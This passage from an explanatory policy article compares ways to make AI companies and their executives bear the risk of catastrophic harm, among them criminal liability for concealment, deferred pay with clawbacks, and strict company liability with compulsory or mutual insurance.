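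Criminal liability for concealment would do the most to address the problem in the first table, since a prosecutor would not have to wait for a catastrophe. Honest executives would also have to do little to comply. Recklessness is harder to prove, because an executive who avoids bad news can say she did not know of the risk. Certification would help, because an executive who had to sign a list of unresolved warnings could no longer claim that nobody had told her about them. Leaving a warning off the list would itself be evidence of concealment.

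With deferred pay, the money is still there to take. British banks must already hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for several years, and can cancel it for serious misconduct or failures in managing risk. Suppose an executive receives her $50 million in shares that she cannot sell for five years. If she loses them only after a catastrophe, the expected loss is at most $50,000. If a regulator can take them for skipping required tests, and has a one in ten chance of finding out, the expected loss is $5 million. Deferral would matter more at Anthropic now that it is a listed company, because its founders could otherwise sell shares before a slow-moving harm appeared. It would not have affected an executive without shares or bonuses. A regulator would also need its own power to take the money, since a founder-controlled board is unlikely to do so.

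Company liability with compulsory insurance is the only one of the six that could make a company pay for the risk of a remote catastrophe in advance. In the first example, the early release added $100 million to the public's expected loss but, under personal liability, only $50,000 to the executive's. If the company were strictly liable for the harm and an insurer judged the risk correctly, releasing early would raise its premium by about $100 million. The company would have to pay that increase the same year, whether or not the disaster ever happened.

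But courts may not hold the company liable. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they think the technology is socially useful. He thinks negligence claims could still push companies to test better, as they have in computer security. In the European Union, by contrast, a directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier for people to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

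Insurers would also struggle to offer $100 billion of cover, or to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. Friedman suggests that developers could insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do. A developer that met minimum safety standards would get basic cover, and could get more by taking further precautions. Its rivals would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer, and would risk their own money by letting a careless developer join.

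Even if the premium were accurate, the company would pay it, not the executive. Zuckerberg would bear about 13% of Meta's premium through his shares. A chief executive with no shares would be affected only if the board deducted the premium from her bonus or dismissed her for increasing it.
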